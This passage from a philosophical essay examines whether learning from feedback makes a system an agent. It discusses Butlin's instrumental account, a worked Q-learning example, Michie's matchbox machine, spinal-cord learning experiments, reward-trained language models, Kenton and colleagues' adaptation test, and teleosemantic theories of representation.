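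Dretske holds that the structuring cause must be learning. The scarlet gilia, a plant he discusses, has flowers that change colour at the height of summer, so it must have an internal state that correlates with the season and causes the change. Daniel Dennett objected that it is unclear why evolution or design couldn't set up the right connections. One could answer that thermostats and plants would then be agents, but Butlin finds this unsatisfying and grants Dretske the point mainly for the sake of argument. *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993) suggests that engineers could load a machine with states that are destined to become representations later. If so, a state could be in place before the machine learned anything, even if it got its content afterwards.

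### Instrumental value

Butlin mainly objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, it receives a picture, assigns a probability to each category, and then receives the correct label. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make the correct label more probable next time. Eventually some pattern of activity inside AlexNet correlates with pictures of pandas and causes it to output "panda", and training has preserved the link between the pattern and the output because of that correlation. So AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions, even though it does not seem to be pursuing anything.

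AlexNet uses supervised learning, in which the feedback gives the correct output for each input. Its answer to one picture does not affect which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, the system's output affects what it encounters next. The feedback consists of the reward and the new situation, not the correct output, and the system may have to pass up a reward now to reach a situation where it can get more.

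Butlin therefore proposes the instrumental view, on which something is an agent if and only if it has come to match at least some of its outputs to its inputs through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. To be sensitive to instrumental value, the process must be influenced by information about which later inputs each output leads to, given the current input, and must have the function of promoting a particular kind of feedback over whole episodes of interaction.

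Butlin requires an agent's learning to be sensitive to what its outputs lead to. It isn't enough for a system to learn and also do things that are useful later. If someone programs a robot to take an efficient route through a maze, each move helps make the next one possible, but the robot has learned nothing.

This is a problem for Räz's leading example. The attacker's next arrow doesn't depend on how the defender responded to the last one, and the reward comes immediately. Butlin does not discuss the invasion game, but excludes most systems that solve "bandit" problems, in which a system must find out which of several options yields the most reward while the state of its environment stays the same. The same reasoning seems to exclude the defender. The model in the maze qualifies, because each step determines where it will be next. A rat that presses a lever qualifies too, since the press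 only brings food within reach and the rat still has to eat it. Excluding the defender would be reasonable, because matching moves to arrows is much like matching labels to pictures, except that the defender has to find the right answers by trial and error. But if the defender is not an agent, learning from the success of one's own activity is not enough for agency, even in a machine that nobody told what to do.

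### From a history to a goal

To connect this kind of learning to goals, Butlin starts with an idea from the philosophy of biology. The heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts pumped blood and this caused hearts to persist. A heart that doesn't pump is therefore malfunctioning, not just behaving differently. Not everything that persists because of its effects has a function, though. For example, a hole in a gas hose might stay open because the escaping gas poisons each person sent to repair it, but nobody thinks the hole's function is to poison people. Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who names specific processes that give rise to functions, including natural selection and learning from feedback.

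Natural selection and learning have a similar structure. An environment supplies inputs, something produces outputs in response, and the effects of those outputs determine which features persist. In natural selection these features are traits in a population, while in learning they are features of one system, such as a bird's dispositions or a network's weights. AlexNet's weights can therefore have functions, just as the heart does.

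To have goals, a system must also store information about how its inputs relate to later feedback, and use that information to change itself in ways that usually bring more reward. We can then explain some of its outputs by what such outputs tend to contribute to reward over an episode. Butlin attributes the goal to the whole system because the whole system, rather than any one part, goes through the episode.

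This avoids the circularity problem in one respect, because the reward signal exists before the system has learned to pursue anything. But natural selection or a programmer made that signal the one that drives learning. Butlin accepts that all real learning has such an origin, and takes this as a reason to be more confident that learning can set standards. The theory isn't meant to explain having a goal in mind, or what psychologists call goal-directed behaviour as opposed to habit. A rat that presses purely from habit could still have a goal in Butlin's sense.

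### A worked example

The method that Butlin uses to illustrate this is Q-learning. For each action *a* in each state *s*, the system stores an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much reward will follow if it takes that action and then acts well. After each action, it computes an error:

R + γQ(s', a') − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward just received, and Q(s', a') is the estimated value of the best action in the new state. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The system then moves its old estimate a fraction of the way towards the new one, as set by the learning rate.

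Suppose a system in state 1 can either take 3 units of reward, which ends the episode, or move to state 2, which brings no reward. One more step from state 2 earns 10 units and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, and all estimates start at 0. In each pass, the system tries both options once and updates each estimate as soon as it has acted.

In the first pass, taking the 3 units produces an error of 3, so the estimate for taking them rises to 1.5. Moving to state 2 brings no reward, and state 2 still has an estimated value of 0, so the estimate for moving stays at 0. The final step earns 10, so its estimate rises to 5. In the second pass, moving to state 2 still earns nothing, but state 2 now has an estimated value of 5. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the estimate for moving rises by half of this, to 2.25, even though moving has never directly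 brought a reward.

| After pass | Take 3 now | Move to state 2 | Final step from state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.00 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 7.50 |
| 3 | 2.63 | 4.50 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 2.81 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| 5 | 2.91 | 7.31 | 9.69 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 8.90 | 9.99 |

The estimates for the two options are equal after the second pass, and the detour's is higher after the third. With more passes, the estimates approach 3 for taking the reward at once and 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the detour. A system that learned only from the reward immediately after each action would never have raised its estimate for the detour above 0.

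The result depends on the system's exploration rate and discount factor, neither of which it learns. Without exploration, it would always choose the option with the higher estimate, so after the first pass it would take the 3 units every time and never learn that the detour was better. If the discount factor were 0.2, the detour would be worth only 2, and the system would learn to take the 3 units. Whoever sets these numbers has some influence over what the system pursues.

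### Looking ahead

Q-learning is a model-free method, which means the system chooses actions using stored estimates of their value. A model-based system learns what its actions lead to and works out the consequences when it has to choose. Butlin's example is the R-Max algorithm, which keeps one table of the states that follow each action and another of the rewards, and calculates the total reward of every sequence of actions up to a fixed number of steps ahead.

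In the example, such a system would record that one option in state 1 yields 3 units and ends the episode, while the other leads to state 2, where a step yields 10. It would then compare 3 with 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and choose the detour. If each action always has the same result, the system can do this after trying each option once.

The two systems end up making the same choice, but they respond differently to change. Suppose the final reward falls from 10 to 2 after both have learned thoroughly. A model-based system that replaces the old entry will make the detour once, find 2 units there, calculate that the detour is now worth 1.8, and take the 3 units next time. With the learning rate above, the model-free system will make the detour six times before its estimate drops below 3.

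Butlin counts both as agents because learning makes each system choose actions for what they lead to. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that systems which search ahead with a model can also reasonably be said to act for reasons. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) sets a higher standard for agency itself, defining it by the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions. On that definition, the Q-learner in the example is probably not an agent, since it never works out what would happen if it did something else. In *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021) describe a predictive world model as part of action control in reinforcement learning. But the Q-learner learns to take the detour without a table of what leads where.

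Another method, Monte Carlo control, uses even less information about which states actions lead to. The system follows one policy many times, records how much reward came after each action in each state, and averages the totals. In the example, it would find that a discounted total of 9 follows the move to state 2, without using an estimate of state 2's value. The states its actions lead to affect what it learns only through their effect on the totals. Butlin considers this enough for agency. Monte Carlo control is probably the best of these examples for anyone arguing that a system can have goals without a model of the world, though the averages may be representations of how much reward to expect.

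Model-based learning has an advantage in explaining flexible behaviour. Suppose you believe that someone has insulted you. Depending on what else you believe and want, you might shrug, hit them or start plotting revenge. Ludwig objects that Dretske's account can't explain this flexibility, because it explains a belief's influence by the particular movement that the state came to cause during learning. In a model-based system, a table entry recording that moving leads to state 2 can influence behaviour in different ways. It favours moving if the reward in state 2 is 10, and staying if the reward is 2. But Butlin describes that table as a learned representation of how actions change the environment. So model-based systems, which best answer Ludwig's objection, are of little help to someone who wants to do without representation.

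### What the history explains

The account does provide a standard for success. After learning, the system in the example does badly if it takes the 3 units, even though it gets a reward, because its training promoted greater reward over the whole episode. A stone that rolls into a ditch can't do badly in this sense, because nothing about its past favours one resting place over another.

It also explains behaviour by its past effects. The system makes the detour because earlier detours led to 10 units, and it will do so even if somebody removes the units before the next trip.

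An investigator can check such an explanation by looking at what happened. This is easiest with machines, because one can inspect every weight after every round. Räz chose an artificial model partly for this reason, since learning in animals is slow and mostly hidden, but warns against generalising carelessly from simple models to people.

Ludwig doubts that this history is what we want to know. If someone asks why you opened the window, you say that you wanted fresh air and thought opening it would help. You don't describe your childhood experiences with windows. A similar doubt applies to the Q-learner. If you know its estimates are now 9 and 3, you can predict what it will choose, and how it got them makes no difference to the prediction.

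Butlin objects that theories that look only at present causes have trouble distinguishing AlexNet from DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games from screen pixels and the score. Neither system does much reasoning before it produces an output, but they differ in why they produce their outputs, and Butlin attributes that difference to how they learned. One could instead distinguish them by their present internal states, since DQN's numbers estimate future score and AlexNet's estimate how likely a label is to be correct. But this relies on what those states represent, so it isn't available to someone who wants to explain agency without representation.

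## Which systems count as agents

If learning from success is what makes something an agent, everything that learns from success should be an agent, and nothing else should be. Butlin's theory is more selective because it counts only learning that takes account of an output's later effects. Even so, it seems to imply that a learning system made of matchboxes is an agent and that a spider building its first web is not yet acting.

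### A machine made of matchboxes

In the early 1960s the British AI researcher Donald Michie used about 300 matchboxes to build a machine that learned to play noughts and crosses. Each box has a position drawn on it and contains coloured beads, with one colour for each possible move. On the machine's turn, a human operator finds the box for the current position, shakes it, and plays the move whose colour comes out. If the machine wins the game, the operator puts each bead that came out back in its box, along with three more of the same colour. After a draw, the operator puts each bead back with one more, and after a loss, the operator keeps the beads.

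Suppose the opening box holds four beads for each of the three different first moves (centre, corner and edge). The machine then opens in the centre with probability 4/12, or 33%. If it wins after opening there, the probability rises to 7/15, or 47%. If it loses, the probability falls to 3/11, or 27%. Boxes for late positions start with only one bead per move, so one loss removes a late move for good. This makes sense because a late mistake is more likely than an early one to have caused the loss. The machine soon learned to hold Michie to a draw.

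After enough games, the matchbox machine's bead counts are neither random nor chosen by Michie. Räz gave the same kind of reason for crediting the trained defender in the invasion game with rudimentary agency. Unlike the defender's moves, the machine's moves affect which positions it faces next, and an early move gains beads because of a win several moves later. Butlin doesn't discuss matchboxes but holds that Monte Carlo control is enough for agency. The bead rule is a crude version of Monte Carlo control, since it credits every move with the result of the whole game and keeps no record of which position leads to which.

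The representational account might or might not count the machine as an agent. Nothing in the boxes seems to stand for winning, so the machine may have no goal. But the number of beads of each colour reflects how well the corresponding move has gone, and those numbers affect which move is drawn. If that is enough for representation, the machine is an agent on both accounts. To exclude it, the representational account needs a more demanding notion of representation.

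A defender of the feedback account could say that the operator may be the only agent present, because the matchboxes do nothing by themselves and the operator reads the board, knows who won and moves the beads. However, a camera and a motor could do the operator's job, and a computer program that stored the bead counts as numbers would play the same way. It would be odd to call the program an agent but not the automated matchboxes.

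I think the better reply is to accept that the machine is an agent.

Butlin's theory concerns minimal agency, which Butlin says does not require planning, emotion or reflection on one's motives. Our reluctance to call matchboxes agents may come from expecting agents to have some of these. The drawback of this reply is that calling something an agent then explains how it came to behave as it does, but gives little indication of whether anything matters to it.

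### Learning without a brain

Some animals can learn from success after losing the use of their brains. *Learning of leg position by the ventral nerve cord in headless insects* reports experiments from the early 1960s in which Horridge suspended headless cockroaches and locusts so that a leg received repeated shocks whenever the foot hung below a certain height. Over about half an hour, the insect kept its leg raised for longer and longer, and so received fewer shocks. A second insect, wired in series with the first, got the same shocks regardless of its own leg's position. After 40 to 45 minutes, Horridge rewired the pair so that each insect's shocks depended on the position of its own leg. The insects that had been able to avoid shocks during training now received fewer than their partners, especially at first. The results were similar when Horridge trained one leg and tested another on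 a different segment, so the change can't have been confined to the trained leg.

Grau, Barstow and Joynes (1998), in *Instrumental Learning Within the Spinal Cord*, used a similar design with rats whose spinal cords had lost contact with the brain. "Master" rats received a shock whenever one hind leg was extended, and learned to keep it bent. "Yoked" rats received shocks regardless of leg position and did not learn this. When both groups could then control the shocks, the master rats relearned quickly, while the yoked rats still failed to learn. Delaying the start and end of each shock by a tenth of a second eliminated learning. *The role of BDNF in spinal learning* reports a 2002 finding by Crown and colleagues that six minutes of intermittent tail shock can prevent this kind of learning for up to 48 hours.

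*Instrumental avoidance conditioning of increased leg lowering in the spinal rat* describes evidence that training does more than strengthen the reflex that bends the leg when it is shocked. In an experiment with five pairs of rats, the spinal rats could also learn to lower the leg. Tests on three more pairs, whose lower spinal cords the experimenters had removed, showed that this part of the cord was essential.

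In *Two inhibitory neuronal classes govern acquisition and recall of spinal sensorimotor adaptation* (2024), Lavaud, Bichara and colleagues, led by Aya Takeoka, looked for the neurons responsible. RIKEN's *brainless memory makes the spinal cord smarter than previously thought* describes their experiment. Two mice hung with their hind legs free, and both received a shock whenever the first mouse's leg drooped too far. Within ten minutes the first mouse was keeping its leg up, while the second had learned nothing. A day later the researchers swapped the roles, and the first mouse still kept its leg up.

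The team then tested six lines of mice, each with a different set of spinal neurons disabled. Mice without certain neurons on the dorsal (back) side of the cord did not learn. Silencing a group on the ventral side a day after training made the cord respond as if it had never learned. Exciting that group made mice return to the learned position 80% faster. So the cord stores something during training and uses it later. A supporter of the representational account could see this as the beginnings of a representation, though the results do not show what it would represent.

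The spinal cord seems to meet Dretske's conditions too. Some state of the cord correlates with the leg's position, and the cord learns to bend the leg in that state because of the correlation. On Dretske's theory, the cord would believe, in a modest sense, that its leg is low. Most people would take this as a reason to doubt the theory. A more demanding representational account could require the cord to represent what bending the leg achieves, and there is little sign that it does. *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function* (Grau, Hudson and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the cord learns because each shock arrives with the leg in the same position. It need not register the response and the shock separately and then work out how they are related.

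Butlin's theory probably excludes the spinal cord. The leg's position affects which shocks come next, but none of these experiments shows the cord learning a movement that helps only by making a later movement possible. The cord's failure to learn with a delay of a tenth of a second suggests that it couldn't learn one.

A simpler feedback account has more trouble with the cord. Its defender could argue that the cord doesn't really learn, because training only modifies an existing tendency. But as Grau and colleagues point out, a rat's lever pressing also builds on existing tendencies. A more promising reply is that the cord and the intact rat learn differently. *A Neural-Functionalist Approach to Learning* (Grau and Joynes, 2005) argues that different parts of the nervous system can solve the same problem by different mechanisms, so passing the same test doesn't show that two systems learn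 in the same way. The rat could then be an agent even if the cord is not, but something about how the rat learns must explain the difference, and learning from success alone is not sufficient for agency.

### Skill without learning

Without any practice, a young orb-weaving spider can build a web that fits the available twigs and catches flies. On Butlin's definition, building this first web is not an action, because it does not result from learning. On the representational account, it can count as an action if something in the spider stands for the web or for the next step in building it.

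Dennett's objection to Dretske, that evolution might play the role he gives to learning, applies here. Butlin suggests that agents may need to be autonomous, meaning somewhat independent of the information that shaped their initial form. The spider's first web shows little such independence. Butlin can add that not everything an agent does is an action, so the spider may still be an agent because of other things it has learned. That makes the verdict less odd, but it still implies that building the web, probably the most skilful thing the spider ever does, is not an action.

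Another option is to let natural selection count as the relevant history. Butlin says in the introduction that having a goal requires a suitable history of "learning or selection", though the definition that follows requires learning. Including selection would allow the spider to count as an agent. But it would also make the scarlet gilia, whose flowers change colour in midsummer, harder to exclude, and learning would no longer be necessary.

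The two accounts differ more clearly on planning programs. Suppose programmers give a chess program the rules and a way of scoring positions, and it chooses moves by searching ahead. Its states represent the current board and possible future boards, so it is a good candidate for agency on the representational account. Butlin says that systems which only plan with a supplied model are not agents, because they don't learn and have little autonomy. Yet the program seems closer than the matchbox machine to choosing moves for their consequences.

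Bacteria raise the same issue, though nobody programmed them. *E. coli* finds food by swimming in a straight line for a while, then tumbling and setting off in a new direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of food has been rising over the last few seconds. This resembles Räz's machine that repeats a move if it just worked. The bacterium responds to its recent results, but finding food this way doesn't make it better at finding it next time.

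Djedovic (2020) argues in *From Life-Like to Mind-Like Explanation* that all living things, including bacteria, are agents because they draw on a range of possible responses to pursue goals in the conditions they meet. Only more complex agents have representations, which let them take the world to be a certain way whether or not it is. On this view, agency requires neither learning nor representation. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) accept that single-celled organisms regulate themselves but deny that these organisms have the autonomy of agents, because their reactions to things like light seem to depend on what kind of organism they are and not on what each has learned.

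Much of this disagreement is about how widely to use the word "agent", and a defender of the feedback account can concede that bacteria have goals in some weaker sense. The spider and the chess program are harder to dismiss, because their behaviour is flexible and complicated in ways we usually explain by citing goals.

### Replicas, frozen systems and copies

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, producing an exact replica of an adult human. This "swampman" greets Davidson's friends and goes home to write philosophy, though it has never learned anything. Butlin accepts that it would not immediately be an agent. Presumably it would become one gradually, since Butlin says that reinforcement learners become agents as learning comes to explain more of what they do.

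We would have every practical reason to treat swampman as an agent from the start, which is a problem for an account that requires learning. If it said it was going to the kitchen for coffee, we could rely on finding it there. But this doesn't clearly favour the representational account. Dretske and others who think that content depends on history must say that swampman has no beliefs either. Only someone who thinks that its present structure is enough for representation can say that it is an agent from the start.

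Engineers often train a system until it performs well and then fix its policy, so that it can no longer learn. If agents are things with the *capacity* to learn in the right way, such a system stops being an agent when its learning stops, and an untrained system is already one. Butlin finds this definition somewhat attractive but prefers to define agents as things that perform actions, where an output is an action if the right kind of learning explains it. On his definition, the trained system is still an agent after its learning stops. This fits what we would say about people, since someone who lost all ability to learn could still make lunch an hour later.

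But a frozen system no longer responds to success. The Q-learner in the earlier example gave up its detour some time after the reward there fell. If someone had frozen it first, it would have kept making the detour forever. So if agency means continuing to adjust one's actions based on their results, the frozen system has lost it.

Finally, one can record what a reinforcement learner does in every situation and use supervised learning to train a second system to do the same. Butlin says the copy is not an agent, even if the two behave identically. The first system learned partly from the consequences of its moves. The second learned only to match a list of correct outputs, and the consequences of the moves affected its learning only by helping to produce that list.

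This follows from the theory, but it means that no test of the two systems' current behaviour could tell us which is the agent. If both store their policies in tables, even the tables could be identical. It is also unclear whether copying the first system's table directly onto another computer would create another agent. Butlin says that the theory is about particular implementations, not algorithms, so the duplicate must have a suitable history of its own or inherit one. If it can inherit one when a file is copied, we need a reason why the supervised copy can't inherit one through training. Perhaps the reason is that the file is a product of the right kind of learning, whereas supervised training builds a new policy. The systems do differ in this way, but it is hard to see why that difference should determine which of them are agents.

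### Language models

When Butlin wrote in 2022, large language models were mainly trained to predict the next word of existing text. In training, the model predicts a word, is given the actual next word, and is adjusted. Its prediction has no effect on what it is given next, so it can't learn to choose words for what they make possible later. People then use the model to write long passages by adding each word it produces to its input. Choosing words for their later effects would now be useful, but the model hasn't been trained to do this. Butlin therefore denied that such models are agents. Some translation systems compare several whole sentences before producing one, but Butlin thought this wasn't enough either, because they don't choose the sentence for its effect on later inputs.

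According to Butlin, the verdict would change if a chatbot could predict how a user would respond to different replies, evaluate the later stages of the conversation that would follow, and use that evaluation to choose a reply. The chatbot could then act for the sake of those later stages.

If Butlin is right about what agency is, the language models of 2025 and 2026 have reached it by a more direct route. After learning to predict text, they are trained further on tasks that take many steps, such as repairing a faulty program. The model opens files, edits them and runs tests, and each command affects what it reads next. If the program works at the end, the model gets a reward, and training makes the choices that led there more likely. This is much like the bead rule, except that the reward is for repairing a program rather than winning a game. The learning is sensitive to what the model's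 outputs lead to over a whole episode, so these models meet Butlin's definition. Their weights usually stay fixed once people are using them, but for Butlin that makes no difference.

The verdict doesn't apply to everything such a model does. It got much of its knowledge and many of its habits from predicting text, so reward may have little to do with how it completes a nursery rhyme. A smaller model that has only learned to imitate a reward-trained model's transcripts was trained by supervised learning, so Butlin would not call it an agent, no matter how well it repairs programs. A user who has access only to the finished models may be unable to tell the imitator from the reward-trained model.

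The new training has less effect on other arguments against counting language models as agents. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue that a language model is not the product of its own activity and doesn't generate its own goals. Rewarding it for repairing programs changes neither point, since its developers choose the reward. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) object that language models imitate human text and can't evaluate their own outputs without an external signal. The claim about imitation is out of date for models trained by reward. The system that learned Atari games from the score also needed an external signal, so that need doesn't distinguish language models from other reinforcement learners.

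van Lier and Muñoz-Gil said in 2024 that language models were not yet agents, because what an agent does must always depend partly on what it has learned and achieved as an individual. They thought that combining a model with an existing agent architecture and modules like Coscientist, an AI system for chemistry research, might be enough. On their view, a model that starts every task afresh might fall short even after extensive training by reward, while one that keeps and uses a record of its own past work would come closer.

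On the representational account, whether the trained model is an agent depends on whether it contains states that stand for its goal and its situation. This training history does not settle the question.

### Would it adapt?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose identifying agents by what a system would do rather than how it came about. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

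Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and with probability 0.25 it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it goes left, the probability is 0.3. Now suppose the probability of slipping rises to 0.75. Going right now gives the mouse only a 0.3 chance of the cheese, so it should go left, because it will probably slip to the right. A mouse that would switch to going left if it knew the ice had got worse is an agent.

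The mouse might pass the test by learning from success, if repeated trials make it aware of the change. A person can also pass by being told that things have changed. A thermostat fails, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would switch the cooler on and off just as it had the heater. Its designers would have built it differently for a cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They also count the process of training a reinforcement learner as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

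The table compares this test with Butlin's theory. Some verdicts are explicit in the two papers, and the others follow from the papers' definitions.

| System | Butlin | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Matchbox machine, still learning | Agent | Agent |
| Isolated spinal cord | Probably not | Agent, if it would learn the opposite response |
| Bacterium | Not an agent | Probably not, apart from its evolution |
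| Swampman | Not at first | Agent |
| Reinforcement learner, frozen | Agent | Generally not |
| Supervised copy, frozen | Not an agent | Generally not |

Kenton and colleagues' test gives the more natural answer about swampman, and it treats the frozen system and its copy alike. But it doesn't exclude the matchboxes, which would adapt if the rules changed so that three in a row lost the game. It also has the awkward implication that if six minutes of uncontrollable shock can stop the spinal cord from learning for two days, the cord stops being an agent for those two days.

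Language models show why the word "generally" matters. If you tell a model that a command which used to copy files now deletes them, it can stop using the command. A model that does this reliably adapts much as a person does, so it can pass the test even though its weights are fixed.

The test doesn't specify what a system must have inside it to adapt. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) builds on the test but also requires that the system be able to represent how actions are related to outcomes. The paper also treats agency as a matter of degree. In its comparison, a thermostat has no such representation, a language model has correlations between prompts and responses, and a human can imagine what would have happened otherwise. Requiring representation makes the test a version of the representational account.

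Kenton and colleagues' method for finding agents distinguishes ordinary variables, such as where the mouse ends up, from "mechanism" variables, such as how slippery the ice is. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that they don't define what makes something a mechanism. One can describe essentially the same situation with or without mechanism variables, and the method finds an agent only when they are included. Kenton and colleagues partly answer this by imagining repeated trials. Changing a mechanism means changing it in every trial, so that the mouse has a chance to adapt, while changing an ordinary variable affects only one trial. This works for a mouse that an experimenter keeps putting back in the middle square, but it is less clear how to divide an ordinary mouse's life into trials.

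### Frames of reference

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) think that such choices are unavoidable. They start from four conditions that many theories share: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue it. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior choice, and they call the set of these choices a reference frame.

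One could draw the boundary of a learning system around its whole neural network or only around the last few layers, treating the rest as part of its environment. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that whether something is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables one includes. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees behaves as if that were its goal, so we need some principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. A fixed policy can also count as adaptive or not, because it produces different outputs for different inputs but always the same output for the same input.

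Some of the disagreements above depend on where we draw a system's boundary. The matchbox machine adapts if we include the operator who moves the beads, but the boxes alone do not. The thermostat is an agent if we include its designers. In these cases, people who seem to disagree about whether something is an agent may be talking about different systems.

Abel and colleagues go further and call the choice of frame arbitrary, but their argument doesn't establish that. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but for most purposes some frames are much more useful than others, and once we have chosen one, the speed is a matter of fact. They leave open how to choose a frame for agency, but suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be a guide. By that standard, we have little reason to attribute to a rock the goal of rolling downhill, since doing so doesn't help us predict anything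 we couldn't already predict from gravity.

Butlin's theory still needs a decision about what counts as one output, even though it is based on what happened during training, which doesn't depend on how we describe it. InstructGPT, an early language model that Butlin mentions, was trained further with rewards for responses that people judged to be good. If each response is a single output, the model gave one answer and received one score, which is like a bandit problem and not enough for agency. But we can also describe the same training with each word as an output. On that description, each word became part of the input for the next, and the reward came at the end of a long sequence, as in the matchbox machine's games.

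## Whether learning from feedback brings representation with it

Those who argued about matchboxes, spiders and copied networks mostly assumed that a system could have a history of success without having representations, and vice versa. Dretske would have disagreed, because on his theory an internal state becomes a representation through learning. If something like this is true in general, anyone who explains a rat's behaviour by its past successes is unintentionally relying on representation too. A second argument for the same conclusion starts from mistakes. A system that learns from its mistakes must have got something wrong, and it is natural to suppose that it got the world wrong, which it could do only by representing the world.

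### Content from past success

A theory of representation has to explain how a physical state comes to be about something. Words get their meaning from the people who use them, but brain states can't all get theirs this way, because that would require a reader inside the head whose own states would also need explaining. According to teleosemantics, which Ruth Millikan and David Papineau developed in the 1980s, a state's content depends on what selection or training shaped it to do.

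Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) illustrates teleosemantics with honeybees. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances. The direction of the dance correlates with the direction of the nectar, and longer waggling correlates with greater distance. Suppose that two seconds of vertical waggling sends the watching bees 400 metres towards the sun. Bees now respond to the dance this way because, in the past, such flights helped the hive when there was nectar at that spot. According to the theory, the dance means that there is nectar 400 metres away towards the sun. If there is no nectar there, the dance is false, even though every bee has behaved normally.

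The bees' standard of success comes from natural selection. Rats did not evolve to press levers, so the states behind lever pressing need a different standard. One of Millikan's suggestions is that learned states inherit a function from the mechanism that produced them. Babies probably evolved a mechanism for tracking individuals by their faces. If baby Zeb learns the look of his father Abe, the new state has the function of tracking Abe. But as Shea points out, this approach works badly for general-purpose learning. Suppose you have heard a loon's song often enough to complete it in your head after a few notes. You evolved to pick up useful patterns in what you hear, but that doesn't determine whether the new state's function is to track loons, one particular loon, or a sequence of sounds.

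Learning from success is more specific, because some outcomes strengthen the behaviour and others don't. If you follow the song to photograph loons, and keep following it because it has led you to them, then the state's function is to track loons. Following the song to a loudspeaker would be a failure. So learning from success seems better able to create contents than learning by mere association.

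### Shea's version

Shea bases content on what he calls task functions. Producing an outcome is a task function of a system if the system does so robustly, across a range of inputs and circumstances, and if producing it in the past helped such systems to evolve, kept the organism alive, or led the system to learn to produce it. An engineer's intention can take the place of this history, but Shea sets such cases aside because they rely on the engineer's own representations. An internal state represents something if the state correlates with that thing, or corresponds to it in structure as a map does, and if this relation explains how the system's internal processing achieves the outcome.

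Shea's simplest example is a machine that moves along a line. One register, *r*, correlates with the machine's position, and another, *t*, holds a value. The machine subtracts *r* from *t* and keeps moving until the difference is zero. At first *t* changes at random from time to time, so the machine visits one arbitrary place after another. Then it happens to stop beside a power source and recharges, and recharging fixes *t* permanently.

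Suppose the power source is at 10. When the machine is at 4, *r* is 4 and the difference is 6, so the machine moves forward until *r* is 10. If a fault adds 3 to *r*, the machine stops at 7, where *r* is 10, and doesn't recharge. On Shea's account, *r* has misrepresented the machine's position, and this explains the failure.

Before the machine first recharged, stopping at 7 would have been no worse than stopping at 10. Shea makes the same point about two monkeys that lightning creates by chance, like Davidson's swampman. One reaches for the grapes it sees, while the other always reaches 15 degrees to the right of them. At first, neither is making a mistake. Once reaching for grapes has fed the first monkey and strengthened its way of reaching, a later miss by that monkey would be a mistake.

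If Shea is right, the feedback account and the representational account are compatible. The machine's history explains why it goes to 10 and why stopping there is a success, while the contents of its representations explain how it gets there from either 4 or 6. This reasoning isn't circular, because Shea's explanation by learning doesn't assume that the learner already represents the reward. In one experiment Shea describes, people gained 100 points for touching a screen inside a green circle and lost 100 for touching inside a red circle that overlapped it. They learned to aim for the part of the green circle outside the red one. The points explain why they aim there, though why people care about points is a separate question. Likewise, a rat that learns to press a lever for electrical stimulation of its brain's reward centres acquires a new task function, even though the pressing is bad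 for its evolutionary prospects.

However, on Shea's theory, learning from success is neither necessary nor sufficient for representation. Natural selection can play the same role, so a spider building its first web may well be using representations. And a system can learn from success without producing an outcome robustly or doing much that could be called processing. The isolated spinal cord is a doubtful case of representation. It learned to keep the leg up, but if that only took a change in the strength of a reflex, there was little processing for contents to explain. Shea accepts that robustness comes in degrees, and that contents explain less when there is less robustness.

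Cao raises a different worry, that basing content on history fits poorly with scientific practice. Neuroscientists posit representations freely and usually justify them by how the brain works now. This is less of a problem with laboratory animals, since researchers often trained the animals themselves and know what they rewarded, than it is for anyone trying to work out what a brain or network represents without knowing its past.

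### Direction without content

Hutto and Myin, in *Evolving Enactivism*, accept most of this history but reject the contents. They defend a radical form of enactivism, the view that minds consist in active engagement with the world. They say that a frog that snaps at a fly is directed at the fly because of how frogs evolved, and that snapping works as often as it does because the frog's states correspond to its surroundings. But on their view nothing in the frog specifies how things are, so nothing in it can be true or false. They call this directedness without content "ur-intentionality". As a review of *Evolving Enactivism* explains, they think content requires public symbols and social practices of communication, so people can have it but frogs can't. Steiner (2019), in *Untangling the Knot of Intentionality*, similarly separates a state's being directed at an object from its having content.

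Hutto and Myin's main argument is that biological norms are not norms of truth. A heart that stops pumping has failed to do what hearts are for, but it isn't false. Likewise, they argue, a frog's internal state failing to do what it is for gives us no reason to call that state false. Teleosemanticists can reply that the two failures differ in kind. Pumping helps the body whatever else is going on, whereas the machine's register *r* helps only by matching the machine's position. When the register fails, it fails to match, which does resemble falsehood more than heart failure does. Hutto and Myin would still say that a mismatch is only a broken correspondence, and that we add the idea of a claim about the world ourselves.

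The neuroscientist Eric Thomson put a harder case to Hutto and Myin. A fledgling songbird listens to an adult's song and may then go for months without singing. When it starts, it babbles, and it gradually learns to match the adult by listening to itself. Birds that are deaf before they start practising never produce the correct song. Some of the neurons involved respond to the adult's song before the young bird can sing it. Thomson concludes that the bird compares its own efforts with a stored template, and that this template is a representation of the song.

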